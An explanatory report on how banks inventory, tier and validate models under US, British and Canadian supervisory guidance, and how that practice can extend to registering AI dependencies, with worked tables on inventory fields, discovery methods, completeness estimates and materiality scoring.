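# Inventories and materiality tiering for AI dependencies in critical institutions

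## What banks list, rank and check

Model risk management is how banks keep track of the mathematical models behind their decisions. A bank lists its models, ranks them by how much harm a failure would do, and has the important ones tested by people who did not build them. Supervisors in the United States and Britain have set out how they expect banks to do this, and their vocabulary is useful to any institution that has to account for its reliance on AI.

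*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, provides the usual definition of a model. Under this definition, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. It has three parts: the inputs, the calculation, and the report that presents the result to someone who will act on it. For example, a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a model, but a spreadsheet column that adds up branch expenses is not. Other regulators may draw this boundary differently.

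Model risk is the chance of harm from acting on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a mistaken assumption or a coding error. Misuse is easier to overlook. A sound model can still cause harm when a bank applies it to a product it wasn't designed for, or keeps using it unchanged after customers change their behaviour.

### One credit-scoring model, from proposal to retirement

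Suppose a bank that has only issued credit cards wants to offer personal loans, with a decision in minutes. Its lending unit proposes a credit-scoring model, a statistical formula that estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history. The head of the unit becomes the model's owner and is responsible for its performance. A team of statisticians develops it. The loan officers who will act on the scores are its users and are responsible for staying within its intended purpose and known limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out these duties in its 2023 *Model risk management principles for banks*.

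The developers first state the formula's purpose, which here is to estimate the chance that a personal-loan applicant stops paying within a year. Without that statement, nobody could later tell when the formula was being used outside its purpose. The bank has no history of personal loans, so the developers fit the formula to data on its credit-card customers instead. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed for such substitute data, provided that developers identify, justify and document it.

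The model goes into the inventory now, before anyone uses it. An inventory is one institution's own list of its models, with the facts needed to manage them. The two US agencies wanted it to cover models under development, models in use and models recently retired. Each business line may keep a list of its own, but one designated party has to maintain the list for the whole firm. For the loan model, the entry might look like this:

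| Field | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the probability that a personal-loan applicant defaults within 12 months |
| Permitted use | New personal-loan applications only |
| Inputs | Application form, credit-bureau file |
| Output goes to | Loan officers; the model that estimates the bank's loan losses |
| Known limits | Data come from credit-card customers; no recession in the sample |
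| People | Names of the owner, developers and validators |
| Status | Under development; no exceptions to policy |
| Validation | None yet; first one due before launch |
| Expected life | Three years |

Most of these fields come from the 2011 guidance. The PRA adds a comparison of intended use with actual use, which would let a bank notice that someone had started scoring car loans with the formula. The fourth row matters because, if the scores are too generous, the loss estimates will also be too low, and the bank will make two mistakes that look independent. The PRA wants inventories to show such direct and indirect links, because a bank that looks at its models one at a time cannot judge their combined risk.

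Next the bank assigns the model a tier, which determines how closely and how often people check it. The bank bases the tier on materiality, which is how much depends on the model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which succeeded the 2011 text, treats materiality as a combination of exposure and purpose. A bank can often measure exposure by the size of the affected portfolio, but assessing purpose takes judgment. The loan book will be small in its first year, but the model decides who gets credit and feeds the bank's loss estimates, so the bank puts it in the second of four tiers. An immaterial model may need little more than a place on the list and monitoring in case it becomes material.

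Validation is a job for people who did not build the model, will not use it and gain nothing from its approval. Regulators want them to provide "effective challenge" as well as a technical report. This means criticism from people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentive. A statistician who knows nothing about consumer lending may test the wrong things, and a junior analyst may write a correct memo that nobody has to answer. An outsider can judge influence with the agencies' test, which is to look for actual cases in which validation changed a model or its use.

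In this case the validators find that the model understates the risk of lending to applicants who have never held a card, because card customers are a poor guide to them. The validators recommend limits, and a separate approval committee decides. The committee could reject the model, as the 2011 guidance advised when flaws were too severe to fix. Instead, it caps loans at $5,000 for applicants without a card history until the bank has a year of its own results. The bank records the restriction in the model's inventory entry. If the business had needed the model urgently, the bank might have launched it before validation finished, as an exception with a deadline, tighter limits and closer monitoring.

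Once the model is live, staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones. They also count overrides, where loan officers set the score aside. A high override rate, or overrides that repeatedly prove more accurate than the model, suggests that the model needs rebuilding. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to review every model at least once a year, but under the Federal Reserve's 2026 text each bank decides the timing. Validators review the model again after a material change to its formula.

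Three years on, the bank has enough personal-loan data to build a better model, so it retires the first one but keeps its inventory entry. The reasons for retirement can help the next developers, and the PRA notes that an old model can serve as a challenger, an alternative whose results staff compare with the new model's. The entry also shows that the loss-estimation model still uses scores from the old formula, so somebody has to connect it to the new one.

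Two groups have overseen this work. The model-risk team, usually part of the risk department, writes the policy, often keeps the inventory, and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks whether the process works, including whether validation happened on time, whether the validators were in a position to report bad news, and whether the inventory is accurate and complete, but does not repeat the validation. Completeness matters because a model missing from the inventory gets no tier and probably no validator. The board, which sits above both groups, sets how much model risk the bank will accept.

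### How far this is law

American supervisors wrote about credit-scoring models as early as 1997, and the OCC issued a bulletin on model validation in 2000. The 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, went beyond validation to cover the whole life of a model, including who governs it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the same text in 2017.

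SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, which sets out how US agencies see good practice, rather than a regulation, which creates legal obligations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined its status in a legal opinion, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), after a question from Senator Thom Tillis. The GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was not binding, but found that it had a substantial effect on how banks ran themselves. That made it a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and the Federal Reserve had never sent it to Congress as the act requires. The law firm Davis Polk writes that bank examiners "long treated" the 2011 guidance as if it carried the force of law.

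The agencies have since limited how examiners can use guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a binding regulation, bars its examiners from criticising a bank for failing to comply with guidance. Banking trade groups welcomed the clarity. Two public-interest groups objected that the rule could weaken the role of guidance in shaping supervisors' criticism of banks. Their comments warned that banks would have more discretion to ignore guidance and that delay in correcting a large bank could lead to a broader crisis.

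On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. They will not criticize banks for failing to comply with it, which applies the 2021 regulation to model risk management. Under a footnote, they may still act where poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The wording on inventories is also softer. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks "should maintain" an inventory, while in 2026 the Federal Reserve describes keeping one as "common industry practice". A large bank is unlikely to abandon its inventory as a result, but an examiner who finds a sparse one now has to base any criticism on the risk it creates.

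SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of both. Later that year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence" in banks, with risk tiers and extensions to model risk management. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that, because of the risks AI brings, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder.

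Britain, by contrast, moved towards more detail. The PRA published its principles, SS1/23, on 17 May 2023, and they took effect a year later for firms permitted to calculate their capital using their own models. They are not law either. The Bank of England places direct requirements in the PRA Rulebook and treats supervisory statements as "non-rule material". In its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA added a sentence stating that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition of permission to use internal models. Under SS1/23, each firm should still give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, assess itself against the principles at least once a year, show the findings to its board, and be able to produce them if the PRA asks.

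### Why banks did it first

Part of the answer is that by 2011 banks were using models to grant credit, price securities, measure risk and decide how much capital to hold. The last use gave supervisors their own reason to care about the models. International rules from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, shaped US capital requirements in ways that encouraged this modelling, and those requirements explicitly obliged banks on the most advanced approach to validate their models. Validation was therefore a legal requirement as well as a matter of guidance, but only for some models at some banks.

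Banks also had examiners to ask for the list. According to the GAO, the Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners in continuous contact with the largest institutions. Banking also tends to produce measurable results that staff can compare with forecasts, such as whether a borrower repays or how much a trading desk makes or loses each day. An institution without these conditions could quickly copy a bank's forms, but it would still lack examiners to read them and outcomes to test them against.

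### Dependence, opacity and unjustified reliance

Two more terms extend the banks' vocabulary to AI in other institutions. An AI dependency is a function that would stop, slow or go wrong if a particular AI system failed or were withdrawn. For example, a hospital may use software that reads incoming scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. If the software goes down, radiologists read scans in order of arrival and stroke patients wait longer. The dependency exists however well the software works.

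Unexplained reliance is acting on a system's output when nobody can show, by explanation or adequate testing, why it should be trusted. For example, a benefits office might buy a fraud score from a supplier and suspend payments to anyone above a threshold. The supplier will not describe its method, and the office has never checked how many of the people whose payments it suspended had done anything wrong.

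Secrecy is only part of the problem in the second case. A bank can have good reason to rely on an opaque system, meaning one whose workings people cannot follow. Vendors often keep their code to themselves, so in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to vary the inputs and see how the output changes, compare the results with other models, and track the vendor's predictions against the bank's own outcomes. A lender that has tested a credit score on many thousands of past loans with known outcomes has grounds for using it on similar borrowers, even if it cannot see the formula. Conversely, a bank is not justified in relying on a ten-line scoring table that every clerk can read if the table is based on borrowers from another region and decade and nobody has checked it locally.

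Opacity still counts against a system. The PRA expects model risk to be higher where a model is hard to explain in plain terms or its output is hard to anticipate. Tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try, but with a readable model a reviewer can at least reason about the rest. Agreement with a second model is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may share a flaw. A good test result also applies only to the system and use that were tested. The lender's evidence covers personal loans to people like its past customers, and it no longer holds if the bank turns to mortgages or the vendor changes the formula. An inventory therefore has to record the grounds for trusting a system separately for each use.

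Anyone applying this outside banking has to decide what to list, find it, sort the entries by materiality, and get the important systems checked. The harder tasks are then to judge reliance on systems nobody can explain, trace the suppliers that many institutions share, and combine the separate lists into a register that covers society's essential services.

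## Deciding what to list and finding it

A bank's definition of a model decides which systems enter its inventory, and supervisors word that definition differently. The supervisory texts include SR 11-7 and its replacement SR 26-2 in the United States, the PRA's SS1/23, and guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which takes effect on 1 May 2027.

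### Four definitions of a model

Under SR 11-7, a method counts as a model only if it produces a quantitative estimate, though it may rest on assumptions and use expert judgment as an input. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, notes that in earlier rounds most banks used this definition, usually with their own additions.

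SR 26-2 is narrower. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies added the word "complex" to the definition of a model and dropped mathematical theory from the list of things a model may apply. They excluded simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. They also excluded deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, unless the rules rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, but it does cover other kinds of AI. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

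The PRA and OSFI both define models broadly. Under the PRA's SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, such as a passage of text. The PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex deterministic methods that strongly affect decisions, even though these are not models. OSFI's definition in E-23 covers theory, judgment and statistical techniques, explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and requires only that the method turn input data into results.

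On a plain reading of the wording, five ordinary systems fare as follows:

| System | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score built by the bank | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Spreadsheet that multiplies loan balances by assumed loss rates | Model: it estimates losses from assumptions | Probably not: simple arithmetic | Model | Model |
| Loan calculator that applies fixed eligibility rules | Probably not: no estimate | Not a model | Not a model, but may need similar controls | Unclear: depends on whether judgment shaped the rules |
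| Language model that drafts credit memos | Arguable: the output is text | Excluded | Model | Model |
| Fraud score bought from a supplier | Model | Model, unless it runs on fixed rules or generative AI | Model | Model |

A narrow definition can exclude the loan calculator, even though an error in similar software led Wells Fargo to refuse mortgage relief to customers who qualified for it. The fraud score's status under SR 26-2 depends on how the supplier built it, which the supplier may not tell the bank.

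A broad definition has drawbacks too. At a roundtable held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk from ten British banks and building societies reported that SS1/23 had brought significant extra headcount and cost. They were still debating what counts as a model, and they discussed the incentive to declassify a system to reduce the work. A business unit that wants a tool quickly has a reason to argue that the tool is not a model, so it should not have the final say.

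### The exclusion of generative AI

The agencies said they left out generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

There is also a technical case for the exclusion. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants said that traditional validation, which tries to understand how a model maps inputs to outputs, was inadequate for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. But several participants also called SS1/23 a pragmatic basis for adopting AI, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. These firms were talking to their own supervisor, so some were probably being polite. Still, their experience suggests that general model guidance can accommodate generative AI if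 testing methods change.

Critics in the United States accept part of the agencies' reasoning. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit but wrong to put nothing in its place. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its generative AI, on general safety and soundness grounds, and the bank now has to answer without an agreed standard. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have a duty to face the risks, even though definitive guidance is difficult to write. The exclusion has also become political. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

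Nearly three months after the agencies promised to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Even so, regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report of 12 June relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

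The OCC's framework on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, followed on 4 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that the framework sets no new requirements for banks but mentions "a complete inventory" as supporting good governance. National banks therefore have no instruction to list their generative AI, though the framework gives their examiners a description of such a list.

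The same framework contains a good argument against defining scope by technique. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. SR 26-2 covers neither, even though the agent can start transactions with customers' money.

A better test for finding dependencies is whether a system's output changes a decision or an action in a function that matters. Each entry can then record the system's technique in a field, so staff can filter the list by whichever regulatory definition applies. Many banks already work partly this way. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a US banking association, 60% of respondents ran their programme for non-model tools within model risk management, up from 38% a year earlier, and 72% marked those tools separately from models. This approach makes the list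 longer, but short entries for minor systems keep it manageable, and a grammar checker can be left out.

### What one entry stands for

An institution also has to decide what it is counting. Suppose a bank uses one foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products run, for 200 tasks. Staff reach it through 12 software products, which the bank buys under three contracts. The bank could record this as one entry or as 200:

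| Unit of record | Entries | What the bank can see | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | How much stops if the developer withdraws the model | Differences between tasks: tidying meeting notes and summarising fraud alerts share one tier |
| Use | 200 | Purpose, owner and evidence for each task | The common model, unless every entry names it |
| Product | 12 | What the IT department can update or switch off | Separate tasks inside one general assistant |
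| Contract | 3 | Price, terms and whom to call | Free tools, and models inside a supplier's product |

The main list is best organized by use, because the reasons for trusting a system apply only to the purpose it was tested for. The OCC's framework is consistent with this, since a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after material changes, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. The model, product and contract then need their own short records, and each use links to them. In this example, the bank would keep 200 entries and 16 linked records. If the developer announced the model's retirement, staff could open one record and see all 200 tasks.

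Two hundred entries may still be too many to keep current, and participants at the Oliver Wyman roundtable recommended grouping similar uses. Two tasks could reasonably share an entry when they have the same purpose, owner and consequences if the output is wrong, so that one set of tests covers both. For example, summarising board papers and committee minutes could share an entry, while summarising a borrower's accounts for a lending decision needs its own.

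General assistants are hard to list because staff invent new uses every day. The bank can keep one entry for ordinary drafting and require a new one when a task becomes routine and its output feeds a decision about a customer or money. Agents that work in sequence need an entry for the whole chain as well as for each agent. This is because, as the American Banker article describes, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an early mistake can pass through several steps before anybody sees it.

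### Six ways to find a system

The most common way to find systems is to ask people. In the ProSight survey, 62% of institutions polled the whole enterprise every year to identify new models and verify the inventory. Typically each manager signs an attestation, a statement that lists the systems the unit uses. Attestation takes little effort, and it is the best source of information on a system's purpose, since the manager knows what the output is for. But it misses anything that staff do not recognise as AI or would rather not declare. Asking "does any software you use score, rank, predict, draft or summarise?" is likely to turn up more than asking "do you use AI?"

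Institutions can find systems that staff built themselves by scanning their code for machine-learning libraries, saved model files and calls to AI suppliers. A similar search of shared drives can pick out spreadsheets with macros, regression functions or long chains of linked formulas. These scans produce many false alarms, since an installed library may never have run, and they do not cover products whose code the supplier keeps. In UK Finance's *Will you be caught out by PRA SS1/23?*, Simon Axon of the software company Teradata suggests tracing who uses a data set to find the models that draw on it. Teradata has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is a sensible way to find forgotten models.

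Purchasing records show what the institution has paid for, including small subscriptions on company cards. They omit free tools and also AI bundled into a larger package, since the invoice for the package may list only office software.

Network logs show which devices connect to known AI services, so they can reveal unapproved tools. Employment and privacy law may limit how closely an employer can read them. The American Banker article calls for inventories to cover browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools used outside the corporate network. Logs can help find the first two but not the third. They also miss AI services that a supplier contacts from its own servers.

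Logs of what staff type into an assistant the bank has already approved would show new uses as they appear. However, Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026) found that a third of the 44 banks it studied keep no logs for their generative models.

An institution can use supplier questionnaires to find AI in the products it buys. It asks each supplier whether the product uses AI, which model, for what task, and whether a customer can switch it off. Unless the contract requires answers, their quality depends on the supplier's goodwill. RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found that only a third always or mostly wrote model-risk requirements into vendor contracts. When a supplier's documentation falls short, 84% of the institutions in the ProSight survey ask for more, and another 10% accept the supplier's assurance.

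AI added to software already in use is the hardest to catch, because it may involve no purchase, installation or new owner. For example, a routine update might add a feature that summarises complaints to a customer-service package the bank approved three years earlier, and staff might start to rely on the summaries within a week. The bank can ask suppliers for notice before they add AI, keep new features off by default where the software allows, and have someone read the release notes for its most important products. It should also repeat the questionnaire whenever a contract is due for renewal.

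These searches are mainly for listing the AI dependencies an institution already has. After that, it takes less work to require an inventory entry before the purchasing department pays an invoice or the IT department releases new software, and to use the searches to check whether people follow the rule.

### What a useful entry holds

An AI system needs every field in the personal-loan model's entry and some further ones. For the language model that drafts credit memos, these might read:

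| Field | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Not permitted | Recommending approval or setting a credit limit |
| Who or what can start it | Commercial loan officers; no other software |
| Data and systems it can reach | The borrower's file, read-only |
| Model and version | Name and version of the foundation model; date of last change |
| Product and contract | Document software; renewal in March |
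| Autonomy | Drafts only; an officer edits and signs each memo |
| Grounds for trust | Credit-review team compared 300 drafts with the files, June 2026 |
| Accountable person | One named individual |
| Fallback | Officers write memos by hand; last tried in April |
| Found by | Network logs; the manager had not listed it |
| Last confirmed | Date, and who confirmed it |

Several of these fields follow the OCC's framework, which, according to Morrison Foerster, suggests that a bank document who or what may invoke a system, what it can access and what actions it could take. The fallback field records whether there is a tested way to keep working without the system. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that banks often have no written fallback plan, even for their most important models. The "found by" field takes almost no effort to fill in, and staff will need it to estimate how many systems are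 still missing from the inventory.

Extra fields improve an entry only if someone maintains them. Small banks in the Deloitte survey store an average of 30 fields per model, medium-sized banks 48 and large banks 63. A new register could begin with five: what the system does, who is responsible for it, which model or product it runs on, what happens to its output, and how staff found it. Once someone has ranked the systems, the important ones can get the full set of fields.

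### Estimating how many are missing

An institution can estimate how many AI systems it has missed by searching in two different ways. If staff attestations turn up 120 systems and a search of purchasing records turns up 90, with 60 on both lists, the two searches have found 150 different systems, because adding 120 and 90 counts the shared 60 twice.

Of the 120 systems that staff declared, the purchasing search also found 60, or half. If that search finds about half of all systems, the 90 it found are about half of the total, which is therefore about 180. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of systems that appear in both, here 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180. The two sources together found 150 different systems, so about 30 are still missing. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, tag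 and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

With numbers this small, chance alone could put the estimate off by roughly 20 either way. The true total could be about 160 to 200, so 10 to 50 systems may be missing.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a system missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. In practice some systems escape both, such as free browser tools, which staff may not think to declare and nobody paid for. If the bank had 180 ordinary systems and 120 free browser tools that neither search could detect, the searches would still find 120 and 90 systems, with 60 in both, and the estimate would still be 180. The true total would be 300, with 150 systems missing from both lists instead of 30.

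The same thing happens in a milder form when some systems are harder to find than others. If careful managers declare their tools and also buy them through the proper channel, and careless managers do neither, the careful managers' tools make up the overlap and both searches look more thorough than they are. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff write "document assistant" and the invoice carries the supplier's brand name, the bank may not notice that the two records refer to one system. Ten missed matches would cut the overlap to 50 and raise the estimate to 216. The overlap will also be too small if the two searches cover different parts of the organisation. The bank can avoid most of these errors by matching records on supplier, product and owner, and by running both searches over the same departments.

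It helps to pair methods that fail for different reasons. Attestations pair better with network logs than with a survey of managers, because attestations and surveys both depend on what managers know and choose to declare. A direct check is better still. The institution picks some departments at random, sends people to sit with the staff and go through their work, and compares what they find with the inventory. If they find 20 systems and only 12 are on the list, the inventory covers about 60% of the systems in use, and a list of 150 implies a total near 250. A sample of 20 gives only a rough figure, but it includes the browser tools. An outsider can check a public register the same way, for instance by searching news reports and contracts for systems it leaves out.

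The count also doesn't measure importance. Thirty missing note-taking tools matter less than one missing system that controls payments, so the direct check should start with the departments that run essential functions.

### Inventory sizes and separate lists for AI

Few banks appear to measure completeness this way. In the Deloitte survey, three out of four banks estimated that their inventory covers at least 75% of their models, but a bank can know that share only if it knows how many models it has. Yet 90% also agreed that their inventory holds information about the entire model landscape in one place, so some of those banks must be describing a list they know is incomplete.

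Inventory size is a poor guide to completeness. Deloitte reports averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized banks and 365 at large ones, excluding the largest outliers. Six large banks had more than 1,000, and the largest inventory had 3,774. RMA's 2024 survey found a mean of 175 quantitative models. In *Model Risk Benchmarking*, inventories range from 25–74 models at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one very large US bank.

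Deloitte suggests that inventories grow as banks get better at identifying models. But it cautions that banks count differently, since one may record a whole credit-rating system as a single model while another lists each formula inside it. A bank could therefore multiply its total by changing how it counts, without finding anything new.

Banks are increasingly listing AI separately from other models. In the ProSight survey, 59% of institutions did so in 2026, compared with 14% in 2025. Part of the increase may come from a different mix of respondents, but RMA also found that, among banks with AI or machine-learning tools, the share that put them in the model inventory fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. ProSight ran its survey before the agencies published SR 26-2, so that document's exclusion of generative AI cannot have caused the shift, though it may well reinforce it. In Deloitte's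 sample, which is mostly European, 76% of the banks that use AI or machine learning still include those models in their model risk framework.

A separate AI list is reasonable if it has the fields that AI needs and somebody acts on it, though many banks never validate the systems on theirs. Separate lists can also hide connections between systems. For example, a language model that drafts credit memos uses the borrower's credit score, so if the score is wrong, the memo will repeat the error. When the score is in the model inventory and the drafting tool is on the AI list, a reviewer of either list may not see the link. A fraud product that combines a statistical score with written explanations could end up on both lists or on neither. A bank that keeps two lists can avoid these problems by giving every system one identifier, making one person responsible for both lists, and testing their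 completeness together.

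## Sorting entries by materiality

Validators cannot test every system in equal depth when an inventory has several hundred entries, so a bank uses tiers to direct their effort. Mistakes in assigning tiers tend to last because few people look closely at a system once it is in the bottom tier.

### What regulators expect a rating to cover

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two US agencies describe how to assess model risk in two steps. A bank first judges a model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. The agencies write that models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally carry more risk than others. The bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions and also reflects the quality of its data.

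Under SS1/23, the PRA expects firms to give every model a materiality rating and a complexity rating. Materiality again combines size, such as the number of customers a model applies to, with the model's importance to decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. Complexity includes the mathematics, the quality of the data, how staff put the model into operation, and how often and how widely they use it. For newer techniques, a firm may also consider how easily people can explain the model and whether its data are biased.

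Neither regulator gives a formula for combining the two judgments. Materiality is how much harm a failure would do, while complexity and inherent risk mostly affect how likely a failure is. A bank might set the tier by materiality and move unusually complex models up one step.

On 7 October 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk management. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the earlier date applies to oversight and risk management systems, which would probably include materiality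 ratings, and the later date to controls over an AI system's life cycle.

The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three factors for rating each use of AI under the MAS approach. Impact is what a failure would do to the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the application and the data. Reliance is how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. Reliance is a useful addition for AI because a language model that drafts letters for a clerk to check should not get the same rating as the same model sending letters by itself.

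None of these lists has a separate factor for how hard a system would be to replace. Banks wrote their rules mainly to prevent wrong answers, but an AI dependency can also cause harm when it stops working. For example, a simple and accurate system that routes payments may need close attention if staff could not route them by hand. A register of dependencies therefore needs a separate factor for difficulty of replacement.

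Regulators also differ on whether to count the effect of controls. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes an assessment of both inherent materiality, before controls, and residual materiality, after them. Setting the tier by the residual rating can be circular, because close checking lowers the residual risk, which moves the system down a tier, where it gets less checking. A bank can avoid this by using the inherent rating to decide how much checking a system gets and the residual rating to tell the board how much risk remains.

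### Decision trees and scorecards

Banks usually turn such factors into tiers with a decision tree or a scorecard. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, in *Model risk tiering*, describe both methods, drawing on their experience as consultants, former bank supervisors and heads of model-risk teams. They found scorecards were more common. Other public evidence is scarce. Global Credit Data's *GCD Model Tiering Survey Results Released* (2024) announced a survey of 18 banks in 11 countries, but only the participating banks can see the results.

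A decision tree is a short series of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. In one that Kiritz and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, the bank asks whether the model measures risk, price or value. If not, the model goes in the low tier. If so, the bank asks whether it uses the model for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reports, and then compares the model's exposure with a threshold. A model used for critical decisions goes in the high tier if its exposure is above the threshold and the moderate tier if it is below. Other models go in the moderate or low tier.

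Anyone can follow a tree like this and see why a model got its tier. It also produces no score that staff might mistake for a precise measurement. But yes-or-no answers are crude, so many models can end up together in the higher tiers. The opening question also works poorly for AI. A chatbot that tells customers whether their deposits are insured does not measure risk, price or value, so it would go straight to the low tier.

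A scorecard adds up weighted points. The sample from Kiritz and colleagues has a maximum of 100 points across four factors: materiality, regulatory exposure, complexity and operations. Operations is worth up to 10 points, with 5 for running on a tool that staff maintain themselves, such as a spreadsheet, and up to 5 for the number of users, scored from one to four. A spreadsheet model with a user score of two gets 5 points for the tool and 2.5 for users. Tier 2 starts at a total of 50 points and Tier 1 at 80.

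The sample also includes overrides, which are rules that replace the calculated tier. One model scores only 59 points but goes in Tier 1 because the bank uses it for stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. The head of model risk can also add points. At some banks this person may raise a model's tier but not lower it, which protects validators from pressure to reduce their work.

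Scorecards handle many graded factors more easily than trees do, and staff can adjust the weights until the results match experienced people's judgment. However, the weights are harder to explain, and a total score of 59 looks more exact than it is. Kiritz and colleagues advise banks to emphasise the tier instead of the score. They also report that some firms now list the tiering tool itself as a model in the inventory and validate it.

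A scorecard with a few overrides is probably the best way to sort a mixed list of AI systems. The scorecard sorts the ordinary entries, and the overrides handle systems too dangerous to sort by an average score.

### A worked score

Suppose a bank scores each system from 1 to 5 on four factors, and Tier 1 starts at a weighted total of 3.5. The bank is rating an AI system that freezes accounts for suspected fraud. It has started with a small portfolio of 9,000 student accounts.

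| Factor | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Purpose | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Complexity | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **3.0** |

The system can cut people off from their money, and nobody at the bank can readily explain its decisions, yet it misses Tier 1. No system with an exposure score of 1 can reach Tier 1 under these weights, because even with a 5 on everything else it would total only 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4.

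A simple system can also score too low. Suppose a basic formula decides which mortgage customers get help with their payments. It covers every mortgage, so it scores 5 for exposure and 5 for purpose. It is easy to read and staff could do the sums by hand, so it scores 1 for complexity and 1 for replacement. Its total is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.4. The low scores for complexity and replacement reduce the total, even though an error could cause people to lose their homes.

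The bank can fix both cases with an override that puts any system scoring 5 for purpose in Tier 1. It needs a written definition of a 5, because owners will argue about that score more than any other. The bank could give a 5 to any system whose loss or wrong output could cause deaths, interrupt an essential service, or harm many people's finances or rights. It should also define "many", perhaps as at least 1,000 people, so that 9,000 student accounts qualify.

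If the bank extends the account-freezing system to twelve portfolios of 9,000 accounts each, or 108,000 accounts in total, the exposure score rises from 1 to 4 on this bank's scale. The total becomes 1.6 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 4.2, well inside Tier 1 even without the override. The replacement score might rise too, since reviewing suspected fraud by hand is harder for 108,000 accounts than for 9,000.

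The bank gets a score of 4.2 only if it rates the twelve uses together. If each portfolio's manager makes a separate entry, the inventory shows twelve systems that each score 3.0.

### How ratings go wrong

In slides for the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), UK supervisors reported cases in which firms' inventories did not match their own tiering policies. For example, a policy might set a minimum rating of medium complexity for AI models while the inventory listed them as low. The supervisors did not say how many firms this involved. Staff can easily find this error by filtering the inventory for AI entries with a low complexity rating, so its presence suggests that nobody at those firms had compared the two documents.

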